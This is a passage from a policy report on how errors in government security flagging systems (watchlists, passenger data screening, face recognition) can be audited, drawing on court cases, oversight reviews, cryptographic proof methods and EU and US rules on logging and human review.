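In the United States, the body best placed to do similar work is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, but its independence is in dispute. James (2026) writes in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that President Trump fired two of its members without cause, and warns that the case over the firings could affect other agencies. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* that the members' lawyer told a federal appeals court in November 2026 that lawmakers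 meant the board to be independent, noting that Congress had moved it out of the president's executive office.

The board's staff still produce reports, and PCLOB's *Oversight Reports* lists recent ones on FBI investigations, airport face recognition and Section 702 surveillance. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), a favourable commentary on the Section 702 report, repeats its finding that the FBI followed the latest rules on searching for Americans 98.5 percent of the time. Staff can evidently still get access and gather figures. But without a board vote, readers can't tell whether members from both parties would have accepted the report's conclusions.

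Even a fully staffed board may not examine accuracy. In July 2024 the board closed a project on how US border officers use airline reservation data, including any targeting based on patterns. In its public note, the board said that changes to the programme had reduced the privacy risk to Americans, but it gave no figures on how often the targeting was right.

DHS's inspector general has audited the face-matching machines used in airport security. If national-security AI includes those machines, *Comment of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center* (2024) goes too far in claiming that no other mechanism in the executive branch provides independent scrutiny of it. But an inspector general covers only one department. When data pass from a border agency to an intelligence agency and back, an auditor needs to follow them through both.

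### The risk of exposing methods

Agencies object that an audit may expose their methods. The objection has some merit, since smugglers can evade criteria they know, and each additional person with access could leak them.

The need for secrecy is a much stronger argument against publishing everything than against an audit. Auditors with security clearance can work on the agency's premises and computers, and write two versions of their report, one classified and one public. New Zealand's Inspector-General left out technical capabilities and operations but still told the public that documentation was incomplete. The ACLU and the Brennan Center ask for similar disclosures about classified systems, including their general purpose, their effects on people's rights and the rules for using them, all of which would be of little use to a smuggler.

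The phone-records documents are a useful test because the government has since released them. It blacked out the names of the terrorist groups and some software tools, but readers can still follow what the NSA did wrong, how many phone numbers were involved and what the judge ordered.

If an agency publicly reports that a scenario flagged three people on one route last week, those travellers and their associates may work out which criteria it used. A yearly total for all scenarios carries much less risk but can hide a bad scenario. The oversight body should therefore get the detailed counts even if the public doesn't.

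### Proving that an agency followed a secret rule

Cryptography offers a way to check some things without showing the rule to the person checking. The first ingredient is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Suppose an agency's rule *R* is to flag every passenger with a score of at least 80. The agency chooses a long random number *r* and publishes the hash

*c* = H(*R*, *r*).

The random number keeps outsiders from guessing the rule. Without it, they could hash the same sentence with every threshold from 0 to 100 and see which result matched. The agency also can't change the threshold later, because the hash would no longer match.

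If a cleared auditor may see the rule, the agency hands over *R* and *r*, and the auditor recalculates *c*. This takes little computation, and a match with the original *c* shows that the rule existed before the decision. To convince people who may not see the rule, the agency needs a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In a standard illustration, a colour-blind inspector holds two balls that look identical to him. An officer claims that one is red and the other green. The inspector puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks the officer whether he swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, she can always tell. If they don't, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the inspector is convinced that the colours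 differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

An agency would use a proof that a computer can check. When the airline's file *x* arrives, the agency commits to it as well, with another random number *s*, and publishes *d* = H(*x*, *s*). After the decision, it proves the following statement:

"I know *R*, *r*, *x* and *s* such that H(*R*, *r*) = *c*, H(*x*, *s*) = *d*, and applying *R* to *x* gives this result."

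The checker sees the two hashes, the result and the proof, but not the threshold or the passenger's data. Kroll and colleagues proposed combining commitments and proofs this way in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They aimed for what they call procedural regularity, which roughly means that an agency fixed its rule in advance and applied it to everybody.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) adapts these tools to court-ordered electronic surveillance. The target must not learn of the order, and the technology company is often barred from revealing it. In this design, judges, police and companies publish commitments to what they do, then prove that their actions are consistent with one another. They can also jointly calculate public totals without revealing the individual figures.

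One simple way to compute such totals is to split each figure into random pieces. Suppose three courts issued 12, 7 and 30 surveillance orders. Each court picks two numbers at random, then chooses a third so that the last two digits of their sum match its own figure. It keeps one of the three numbers and gives one to each of the other courts. The courts keep only the last two digits of every number and sum.

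| | Given to court A | Given to court B | Given to court C | Secret figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From court A | 40 | 85 | 87 | 12 |
| From court B | 63 | 21 | 23 | 7 |
| From court C | 5 | 50 | 75 | 30 |
| Published sum | 8 | 56 | 85 | |

The published sums add up to 149, which gives the correct total of 49. No court has seen enough to work out how many orders either of the others issued. But if a court starts with a false figure, the total will be false too, so it helps to tie the figures to earlier commitments.

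Frankle and colleagues built the system as a demonstration and found that it ran efficiently at the scale of the US federal courts. A federal judge quoted by MIT CSAIL (2018) called it a proof of concept.

Proofs about large AI models are much harder. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) considers them too computationally demanding for language models with tens of billions of parameters. He proposes a less demanding substitute for funding agencies, which also have to keep applicants from gaming their criteria. The model runs in a protected part of a computer chip, and the chip signs a record of which model, instructions and input the agency used. An auditor can compare that record with the approved versions, but has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

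None of these methods can show that a rule is any good. An agency could prove that it had checked every passenger against a scenario based on an op-ed. As with a hash chain, the proof would be valid even if the airline had sent the wrong booking date. The methods also can't reveal a second system that the agency never mentioned, or show whether an officer thought about a flag before approving it.

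Somebody also has to decide what the agency should prove. Suppose the NSA had been required to prove that each search of its phone-records database started from an approved number. The 31 analysts could not have done so for their 2,373 unapproved numbers, so the breach would have been discovered immediately. But the agency's lawyers thought the rule applied only to that database, and a proof based on their interpretation would not have covered the alert list.

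## Complaints and court cases as evidence of error

People whose phone numbers were on the NSA's alert list could not complain, because the programme was secret. Someone who learns that an agency has acted on a flag can supply facts missing from the agency's files. For example, a passenger whose airline had rebooked her knew when she had bought her ticket, and the correct date entered the record only because she complained.

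Sometimes a complaint proves an error by itself. Parents of children wrongly flagged on the way to a flight did not need to see Canada's no-fly list to know that their child was not the suspect. ICLMG, a Canadian civil-liberties coalition, credits these parents with winning an important safeguard, the Canadian Travel Number, which lets the government tell a traveller from a listed person with the same name. At first the parents had little choice but to lobby ministers and members of parliament. Public Safety Canada (2023) acknowledges that travellers delayed by a false name match used to have no redress procedure, so the government could have made many mistakes without receiving a formal complaint.

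Complaints are a poor way to count errors. Nearly all the grounds TSA lists for seeking redress in the United States involve something the traveller notices, such as a refused boarding pass or an extra search. The 59,000 Canadian travellers whose details went to US authorities had noticed nothing. People also complain about random searches, because these feel much the same as searches prompted by a flag.

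The reply to a complaint may not reveal whether the person is on the terrorist watchlist, because US policy is generally to neither confirm nor deny it. The FBI also tells local police not to tell drivers they stop about their watchlist status. An agency may correct its own entry while another agency keeps the old one. An appeals court opinion on FindLaw names four bodies that receive watchlist data, for visas, border checks, immigration benefits and air travel. One mistake can therefore cause problems in several places, and a person who complains about one of them may assume the reply settles the rest.

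### Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security

In November 2004 Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in San Jose, filled in a form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford. He was supposed to tick the watchlists on which she should *not* appear, but he ticked the ones he wanted her on. Alsup (2014), the trial judge, found in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* that Kelley had meant to nominate her for extra airport screening, a visa database, and lists used by Canada and Australia. She ended up on the no-fly list and a border-inspection list instead.

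On 2 January 2005, police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Ibrahim, who was recovering from surgery, and held her for about two hours. Officials decided that she should not have been on the no-fly list, removed her from it and let her fly the next day, but they did not find out how she had been put on it. Kelley learned of his mistake in September 2013, when lawyers questioned him under oath in Ibrahim's lawsuit.

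Her difficulties continued after the correction. The State Department had a stack of pending visa revocations, including hers, that an official said contained "virtually no derogatory information". The office didn't have time to ask each FBI agent for the reasons, so it treated the opening of an investigation as enough to suggest that someone might be ineligible. It revoked her student visa on 31 January. A week later an official guessed that she would probably qualify for a new one.

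Ibrahim tried to return in March 2005, was refused boarding, and filed a complaint. A year later she received a reply saying that officials had modified her records "where it has been determined that a correction to records is warranted". She could not tell from this whether anyone had made a mistake or whether she was still on a list. In the meantime, officials had taken her off the list for extra screening and, at about the same time, added her to the Canadian and Australian lists. The government gave no reason for this at trial. Officials removed her from the central watchlist database in September 2006, put her back in March 2007 and removed her again in May.

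Ibrahim had sued in January 2006. The trial court dismissed all or part of her case twice, and an appeals court revived it twice. In April 2013, according to The Intercept (2014), Attorney General Eric Holder claimed the state secrets privilege and swore that the information she wanted could significantly harm national security. By the trial that December, the government conceded that she posed no threat and had never posed one to aviation. An older daughter, a US citizen who was due to testify, missed the trial because she too matched an entry in the database.

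Alsup ordered the agencies to search all their watchlists and related records for traces of the 2004 form. They had to delete each trace or add a correction in the same paragraph, then describe under oath what they had done in each database. He doubted that the 2005 correction had gone far enough, because changing the central database did not automatically change data that other agencies had already copied. The government also had to tell Ibrahim that she had been off the no-fly list since 2005, which part of the law it had used to refuse her visas, and that she could apply for a waiver.

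The ruling doesn't establish that everything the government did to her was a mistake. Officials put her back in the database in October 2009 under a secret exception to the usual standard of suspicion, and they refused her a visa that December and again in 2013. Alsup read the classified information behind the refusals, which was different from the 2004 nomination, and concluded that, if accurate, it justified them. Ibrahim never saw this information, so she couldn't point out an error in it the way she eventually could with the form.

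### The US redress procedure

Since 2007 travellers have complained through the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). Its staff first check whether a complaint concerns the watchlist. If it does, they pass it to the FBI-run centre that maintains the list. The centre checks whether the complainant is the listed person, whether that person still belongs on the list, and in which category. The traveller eventually gets a letter, which may contain a seven-digit number to enter when booking flights. The number helps prevent another mix-up.

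GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) has the latest detailed figures. US citizens, nationals and permanent residents made about 20,000 complaints from December 2021 to September 2023, and 289 of these (1.5 percent) concerned people who were on the watchlist or whom officials had mistaken for someone on it.

| Outcome | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change in status | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
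| Mistaken for a listed person | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive category | 9 | 3% |

Only the 21 mistaken identities are clearly errors. Some of the 88 removals probably are too, but others may involve people who were listed correctly and have since cut ties with a suspect. A result of "no change" doesn't prove that the listing was right, either. At the time Alsup described the procedure, the centre's redress staff relied on existing records and did no new fieldwork, though they could ask the nominating agency for more. If an informant's false story was in the file, staff rereading that file might well accept the story again.

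Of the 268 complainants who were on the list, 97, or more than a third, were removed or moved to a less restrictive category. That rate can't be applied to everyone on the list, because people with a good case may be more likely to complain. But it is high enough to raise the question of how many similar entries nobody has challenged.

Earlier figures support this. Alsup quotes a 2007 audit which found that 20 percent of 388 closed complaints led to a removal, and that 45 percent of the watchlist entries connected with complaints were inaccurate, incomplete, out of date or wrongly included. Apart from the complaints, the auditors checked 105 records, and 38 percent of these had errors or inconsistencies that the centre's own quality checks had missed.

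US persons whom an airline turns away because of the no-fly list can also ask for confirmation of their status and, where possible, the reasons. Nine did so in the period GAO studied. Officials moved one to a less restrictive category, and the other eight cases were still open when the period ended. One person appealed to the head of TSA and stayed on the list.

GAO could not go back further because DHS had not tracked all the necessary data before December 2021. GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies, including that they set overall time limits for answering complaints. In August 2025, 23 of the recommendations were still open.

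A lawsuit can lead to someone's removal from a watchlist without a finding of error. When the watchlist centre learns that a complainant is also suing, it gives the agencies involved ten days to update the file, which may lead to the person's removal. The FBI (2023) asked the Supreme Court whether such a removal ends the case. Yonas Fikre, an American whom the government had taken off the no-fly list in 2016, wanted a ruling on why he had been on it. The court decided unanimously in 2024 that his case could continue, because the government's promise not to relist him on current information did not rule out relisting him later for the same kind of reason.

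### Canada's no-fly list

Complainants cannot see some errors because they lie in what officials wrote, or failed to write, in the file. NSIRA's *Review of the Passenger Protect Program and Secure Air Travel Act* (public summary, February 2026) found several such errors in Canada's no-fly programme. The law requires the public safety minister to reconsider every listing every 90 days. Everyone on the list had met the legal criteria when first added, but officials did not always document their reasons for keeping people on it, and NSIRA found six late reviews.

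The minister's delegate also relisted six people without the necessary grounds, according to Global News' *Some on Canada’s no-fly list kept on without ‘necessary grounds’*. The delegate had previously decided to remove two of them and had no new information to justify reversing that decision. For a third, the latest case summary clearly indicated that the person did not meet the legal threshold. The delegate kept the other three on the list for reasons unrelated to the threshold.

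The size of the list is secret, so six could be a large or a small share of it. NSIRA also found that decisions to list people were not always consistent with decisions made when the same people tried to fly or challenged their listing. Nobody had a system for comparing these decisions. NSIRA recommended that the department build a complete record of every confirmed match, what officials did about it and what happened afterwards.

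NSIRA was more positive about screening. The government now matches names instead of airlines, and NSIRA found that this change had reduced errors. But NSIRA examined whether the programme followed the law, not whether it makes flying safer. FIPA, a group that republished the coalition's statement on the review, points out this gap and adds that NSIRA did not look at how agencies choose whom to nominate. The names that officials receive could be a biased selection, even if officials apply the criteria correctly to each one.

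### Records that criminal courts demand

A criminal defendant can demand far more information than a traveller can. US prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defence and much of the other material behind their case, in a process called discovery. Investigators who expect this have a reason to keep good records from the start.

FedScoop's *Homeland Security Investigations needs auditable AI, official says* quotes Peter Hatch, a senior intelligence official at ICE's investigative arm. He says the unit's work is subject to discovery, from emails and notes to the inputs and outputs of AI tools. Before it acquires a tool, the unit therefore asks whether staff can audit the outputs and open the source documents. Investigators who use AI to build a case must document its use in their reports. Hatch was speaking at an industry event, and his description of the rules doesn't show how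 often defendants receive these records.

Defendants sometimes need a court order to get records of an automated search. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to disclose details of a face-recognition search that New York police had run, including the software's error rates. Such information lets the defence ask how the suspect compared with the other candidates, or whether somebody edited the photograph. But an order can't recover a list of candidates that nobody saved, so these orders matter mainly because the prospect of one gives agencies a reason to keep records.

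Many security flags are unlikely to be tested in court. Hatch contrasts his investigators with colleagues at the border agency and the coast guard, who have special powers that don't require probable cause. If border officers search a flagged traveller and find nothing, there will be no charge and therefore no discovery. If a tool produces 1,000 leads and 50 of them end in prosecution, the courts will see mostly leads that produced evidence. The other 950, which probably include most of the errors, will stay in the agency's files, if the agency keeps them at all.

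An automated lead can also be missing from the file of a successful case. A tool may flag a car, which a patrol then stops for a broken light. If the patrol finds drugs in the boot, the case file may begin with that discovery. Because the drugs are real, the court may never hear about the tool or how many other drivers it flagged. Most US defendants plead guilty, often before anyone has examined how the investigation began.

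ICE's investigators are planning to use AI to generate leads. They have decided that the stricter "high-impact" rules don't apply to some of these tools, because the outputs only support decisions and somebody reviews them first. Hatch's standard of checking every step would be a good substitute for those rules if the unit applied it to leads that produce no results, but discovery gives it no reason to.

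### The English presumption that computers work

Disclosure helps defendants less where courts presume that the computer was right. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales using a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission thought this requirement impractical and recommended its repeal. The courts then fell back on an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless evidence showed otherwise. This is sensible enough for a parking meter or a station clock, since faults are usually obvious and it is tedious to prove that there were none.

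The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office often prosecuted the sub-postmaster who ran the branch. English law lets private bodies bring such cases, and the Post Office brought roughly 700 of the 900 or more that led to convictions between 1999 and 2015. Many defendants could not explain the shortfall. To rebut the legal presumption that the computer was working properly, they needed evidence of a fault, which was in error logs held by Fujitsu.

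Seema Misra's lawyers challenged Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, at her trial in 2010 and complained repeatedly that the prosecution had not disclosed enough about it. The judges let the case proceed, the jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls in branch accounts and that the early version was "not remotely robust". In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of Misra and 38 others. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose Horizon's problems and had in effect left defendants to prove that no money was missing.

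In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned it in writing after hearing that someone had ordered the shredding of minutes from a call about Horizon's faults. When courts presume that a computer works correctly, a defendant needs such minutes to show otherwise, so keeping them is risky for the organisation that relies on the computer.

Parliament quashed most of the remaining Post Office Horizon convictions by a special law in 2024 but left in place the legal presumption that computers work correctly. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice began collecting views on how to change the presumption for evidence that software generates. Paul Marshall, a barrister, and several computer scientists had earlier proposed to the ministry that anyone who relies on such evidence should first disclose the system's known errors and show that the organisation manages faults and software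 changes properly. Under such a rule, a police force that used a plate-reader log to place a car near a burglary would have to produce the reader's error history. A force that had no error history would struggle to rely on the log, as the proposal intends.

### Who should pay for a missing record

Suppose a traveller claims that a flag against her was wrong, and the agency has no record of why it raised the flag. Whichever side has the burden of proof will lose, even if it is right. The law can't avoid harming somebody, but only the agency could have made the record, and it could have done so easily at the time. Putting the burden of proof on the traveller also gives the agency a reason not to keep records.

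ACLU's *FBI Inspector General Reports 35 Percent Error Rate On Terror Watchlist* describes an audit that found more than 50,000 records with no explanation of why the person was on the watchlist. Officials could not assess the reasons for listing these people, so they could not remove them.

Canada removes a person's name from its no-fly list if the minister does not decide their application for removal within 120 days, according to Public Safety Canada's *If You Have Been Denied Boarding Under the Passenger Protect Program (PPP)*. The minister can extend the period by notifying the applicant in time. Before Parliament changed the law in 2019, an application left undecided in time counted as a refusal.

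Courts have long drawn conclusions from missing evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The judge told the jury to assume that the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. US federal courts are more cautious with lost electronic records, and may tell a jury to assume that one was unfavourable only if the party who lost it meant to deprive the other side of it. This rule gives little help to someone in a dispute with an agency that never made a record.

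How strongly a missing record suggests error depends on why it is missing. Suppose one flag in five is wrong, and officials fail to keep records for 60 percent of wrong flags but only 20 percent of correct ones. Among 100 flags, 12 wrong ones and 16 correct ones will have no record, so a flag without a record has a 43 percent chance of being wrong, up from 20 percent. That is a good reason to investigate, but not enough by itself to decide a civil case. If the agency instead deletes every record after 24 hours to protect privacy, the chance stays at 20 percent, and a missing record is not evidence of error.

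The case for making the agency pay must therefore rest on incentives as well as probability, and a rule about the burden of proof is the better model for this. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, an employer's pay system was so opaque that women could not tell why they earned less on average than men. The European Court of Justice required the employer to prove that the system did not discriminate, and nobody had to show that the employer had destroyed evidence. A similar rule for flags could apply once a traveller shows that the agency acted against her and should have kept a record of why.

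Agencies will object that a record may exist but be secret, and that if they lost whenever they withheld a file, they would have to choose between exposing an informant and taking a suspect off the list. This is a serious objection to drawing an inference from secrecy, but a judge or a cleared inspector can check whether a file exists without showing it to the traveller, as Alsup did when he read the classified material on Ibrahim. The inference would then apply only where the file was empty. Secrecy should not help the agency either. In Ibrahim's case the government agreed not to rely on evidence it had withheld, then asked the judge to dismiss the case because it couldn't disclose that evidence. He refused to do so over the form, but he accepted the secret evidence on the visas, and Ibrahim lost that part of the case without knowing what the evidence was.

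Cost is a weaker objection if the duty covers only flags that led to a search, a refusal or some other act against a person. People whom officers cleared and left alone will rarely have a claim. The rule would need to excuse deletion that the law requires, or agencies would keep everybody's photographs for years.

A court can respond to a missing record without ordering a dangerous person off a no-fly list, which is the most worrying possible outcome. It could cancel the undocumented flag and give the agency a short time to reassess the person and write down its reasons. Alsup left the government a similar option when he told it to disregard Kelley's form for all purposes. The government could still nominate Ibrahim again if it filled in the form correctly.

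## What the law requires and whom it exempts

A court can more easily hold a missing record against an agency if the law required the agency to keep it. That requirement varies by country, and often by which of a country's agencies raised the flag.

### Police data in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive, covers police and other bodies that use personal data to prevent or prosecute crime or to protect public security. It sets minimum rules that every member state must write into its own law.

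Article 11 forbids decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they harm someone's legal position or significantly affect that person. A state can lift the ban by passing a law with suitable safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene. An agency can also avoid the ban by having an officer approve every flag after a glance, a loophole that Green found in many such rules.

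Article 25, in *Chapter IV Controller and processor*, requires police systems to log six operations: collecting, altering, consulting, disclosing, combining and erasing personal data. When somebody consults or discloses data, the log must show when and why, and as far as possible who did it and who received the data. An inspector could use such a log to catch an officer who looked up a neighbour. But the list does not require police to record a score, a threshold or the result of a search.

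Other articles address error more directly, requiring police to keep their data accurate and be able to demonstrate that they do. Police must also separate facts from personal assessments as far as possible. If they pass on incorrect data, they must notify the recipient without delay, so a European police force that had searched the rebooked passenger would have had to tell the foreign agency about the wrong booking date. But police have nothing to report until somebody notices the mistake, and the directive doesn't specify how thoroughly they must check for errors.

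Inspection is the strongest part of the directive. An independent authority in each country can demand all the data that police are processing and any other information it needs. It can order corrections or ban the processing. Police may refuse to show people their own files where national law allows this, for example to protect an investigation or national security, but they must document their reasons and make them available to the authority.

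The directive does not apply to activities "outside the scope of Union law", and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Intelligence services therefore answer mainly to national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. Whether EU law applies can depend on who analyses the data. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered laws that make telecom companies analyse their customers' traffic and location data for signs of terrorism. It applied EU law and required a person to re-examine every positive result before the state acts against anyone. If an intelligence service runs the same analysis itself, without involving the companies, EU law may not require that check, even though the person flagged would be in the same position.

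### Passenger data and the *Ligue des droits humains* judgment

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016) covers airline booking data, known as passenger name records (PNR). Each country has a passenger information unit that compares bookings with databases and with "pre-determined criteria", much like Canada's scenarios. Before the unit passes a match to the police or another authority, somebody must review it individually "by non-automated means". The authority that receives it may not base a significant decision on the automated result alone. The unit must log every collection, consultation, disclosure and erasure of data and keep the logs for five years.

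Under the directive, the unit may keep a match only for as long as it needs to inform the authorities. If the reviewer finds that a match was wrong, the unit may store that result to avoid repeating the mistake, but it doesn't have to. The statistics that countries send to the European Commission every year need to cover only the number of passengers whose data they collected and exchanged, and the number identified for further examination. A country could meet that minimum without counting wrong flags. The German figures discussed earlier exist because members of parliament asked for them.

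In 2017, a Belgian human-rights association challenged Belgium's law implementing the directive. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but read much more into its text, interpreting it narrowly enough to change what passenger information units have to do.

The judges had figures showing that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found the automated match wrong for at least five out of six people identified. They accepted that false positives and false negatives limit the system's usefulness, but still considered it suitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime because it had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. They added that its suitability "essentially depends" on the human check working properly.

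That relies heavily on the reviewers. The five-in-six figure comes from their own rejections, so, like any confirmation rate, it doesn't show whether they rejected the right matches.

The Court did at least specify what the check must involve. Countries must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing discriminated. The unit must not pass on a match without reasonable suspicion. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result. The unit must also document all the processing it does before a flight, including the individual review, so that somebody can verify that it was lawful.

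The criteria must also take account of both incriminating and exonerating circumstances, so a criterion based on late bookings might have to allow for passengers whom an airline rebooked. The unit must review its criteria regularly and use its experience to reduce false positives. It can hardly do so if it has deleted the matches that reviewers rejected. The directive makes storing those results optional, but the judgment arguably requires some record of them.

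The Court also held that requiring criteria to be "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention or review. It added that such systems may be so opaque that nobody can understand why the program produced a match. That would prevent the reviewer from checking the match and the passenger from challenging it in court.

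These two reasons lead to different results for a common kind of software, a neural network that an agency trains on old cases, tests and then freezes. The network no longer changes by itself, so it seems to satisfy the requirement that criteria be fixed in advance, but it is still just as hard to understand. The Court explicitly prohibited only systems that modify themselves, so it seems unclear whether a frozen but opaque model is allowed.

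The judgment also requires authorities to ensure that passengers can understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court, though authorities need not reveal the criteria at that stage. If a passenger does go to court, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), an academic blog on constitutional law, supervisory authorities must also have robust access to the content of the criteria.

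*A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a legal commentary on the judgment, suggests that the Court seems to have introduced a duty to notify people of positive matches. That would be a large change for people whom officers clear before their flight lands. The passage can also be read more narrowly, because it concerns authorities that take decisions about a person, and someone whom the reviewer has cleared may never reach those authorities.

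One part of the ruling protects privacy but makes some auditing harder. The directive let countries keep everyone's booking data for five years, with names masked after six months. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), countries may now keep data beyond the first six months only for passengers who show objective evidence of a risk, such as a verified match. If a smuggler flies in unflagged in January and police arrest him in September, the unit should no longer have his booking and can't find out why its criteria missed him. The unit can still keep anonymous totals, but any study of missed cases that needs the original bookings has to be done within six months.

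### The EU's AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 addresses the software more directly. Its strictest ordinary duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include some systems that police use to profile people, some that border agencies use to assess the security risk a traveller poses, and face searches that identify people at a distance.

Such a system must be able to log events automatically, and the agency using it must generally keep the logs for at least six months. For remote face searches, the Act requires the logs to record at least when the agency used the system, which database it searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. It does not require them to include the input for searches that found nobody, which an auditor would also need to measure how often the software misses people who are in the database. Six months is also short for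 errors that surface slowly. The FBI agent who incorrectly filled in Rahinah Ibrahim's watchlist form learned of his mistake almost nine years later.

The Act is more precise about human review than older laws are. The people who oversee a high-risk system must have the competence, training and authority to do it. The system's design must help them understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. Two people must separately confirm a remote face match before anyone acts on it. But a country or the EU can drop this two-person requirement for policing, migration and border control if the requirement is disproportionate under its law. That exemption covers most of the agencies this report discusses.

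Under the Act's preamble, systems that only carry out rules written by people do not count as AI, so the Act may not cover a hand-written scenario for selecting passengers to flag. The *Ligue des droits humains* judgment pushes border agencies towards such rules. A unit that avoids machine learning to comply with the judgment may therefore not have to meet the Act's standards for logs and oversight.

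The Act does not apply to AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever runs it. If an intelligence service lends its face-search software to the police for ordinary investigations, the Act covers the police use because the software is no longer used exclusively for those purposes.

None of the high-risk duties are in force yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, which include policing and borders. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay gives agencies 16 more months to build logging into their systems, but during that time the Act does not oblige anyone to log the flags those systems produce.

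### US civilian agencies

The main US rules are in Memorandum M-25-21, not in a statute. The White House budget office issued it in April 2025 to tell federal agencies how to manage "high-impact" AI. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it for harm and train its operators. Agencies must also provide fail-safes, a consistent way to appeal and a way for users to give feedback. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply, and the budget office told them to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not.

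These duties concern the system as a whole. An agency could test a model, monitor it for harm and offer appeals without storing a usable record of each flag, although its monitoring would be rather weak. The agency decides whether a use is high-impact. The memorandum also lets its chief AI officer waive a requirement in writing, for instance if meeting it would seriously impede critical operations. Outsiders depend largely on the public inventories and on what an inspector general or GAO chooses to examine.

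A few months before the deadline, FedScoop found that the FBI had not completed the required steps for any of the deployed high-impact uses in its inventory, all of which were in law enforcement. The FBI had started about five new projects that generate leads from suggested face matches and other data, and four were already in operation. The three entries clearly labelled as face recognition have start dates in 2025, although the bureau had reportedly used the technology for years. These entries may describe new tools, but then the inventory should also have listed the older ones.

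DHS published a revised inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline, listing over 50 high-impact uses in various stages of deployment. Because of the delay, nobody outside the department could tell whether it should have stopped any of them, though the delay does not prove that the safeguards were missing in April.

Some entries lost information. The border agency had classed "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" as high-impact and filled in the sections on risk management. In July it reclassified the tool as "presumed high-impact but determined not", gave no reason and deleted what it had written. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that the agency had done the work and then removed the evidence. He said the file gets shorter when DHS decides that a system is less risky than it thought.

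The downgrade may have been correct, but a reader can't tell, because the old assessment is gone and no reasoning has replaced it. DHS handled another downgrade better. For a visa database with face recognition, it explained that the output is not a principal basis for any decision and that the tool works as an advanced search function. One can disagree with that explanation, since a face match that makes an officer suspect fraud could easily influence what happens next, but DHS at least gave its reasons.

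ICE had been operating its tool for reading license plates since September 2025 when it reclassified the tool as a pilot in July, about ten months later, without explaining why. Pilot status is meant for short trials. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration, among other conditions, though agencies should still apply the practices where practicable. ICE also removed every entry on the tool's safeguards, but little information was lost because all of them had read "in-progress".

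Some entries also improved. DHS reclassified a TSA screening tool called "Answer Engine" as high-impact and described its safeguards, but marked the appeal process as not applicable. ICE gave a fuller account of a translation tool used in immigration interviews, including its vendor, risks and mitigation. According to the same entry, the tool had been in use since June 2025, but the previous inventory still listed it as not yet deployed.

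ICE has also retired the Hurricane Score, its model for predicting who would abscond. FedScoop quotes a researcher's guess that the score had not helped in the way ICE intended. After seven years of use, ICE should have records that show whether it did. Retiring the system doesn't undo its errors, and someone kept under stricter supervision because of a wrong score would still need the old record to prove the error.

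### US national security systems

M-25-21 does not cover national security systems. US law defines these mainly by function, and they include systems used for intelligence work, military command and weapons, and systems that handle classified information. One agency can have both covered and exempt systems. For example, the memorandum would normally cover an FBI face search in a robbery case, but not a classified counterintelligence tool.

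From 2024, under President Biden, national security systems had a parallel framework with its own list of high-impact uses, minimum practices and internal inventories. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the Biden memorandum and its "associated guidance". President Trump signed it on 5 June, and it ordered officials to issue a new policy on governing AI in these systems within 90 days, along with a classified annex. The policy is to be as consistent as possible with rules such as M-25-21, but only "to the extent appropriate".

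The 90 days ended on 3 September, and the policy was apparently still not public by early October. It may exist in classified form. Until it is public, outsiders won't know whether an intelligence agency must log its flags, have a person review them or count its mistakes.

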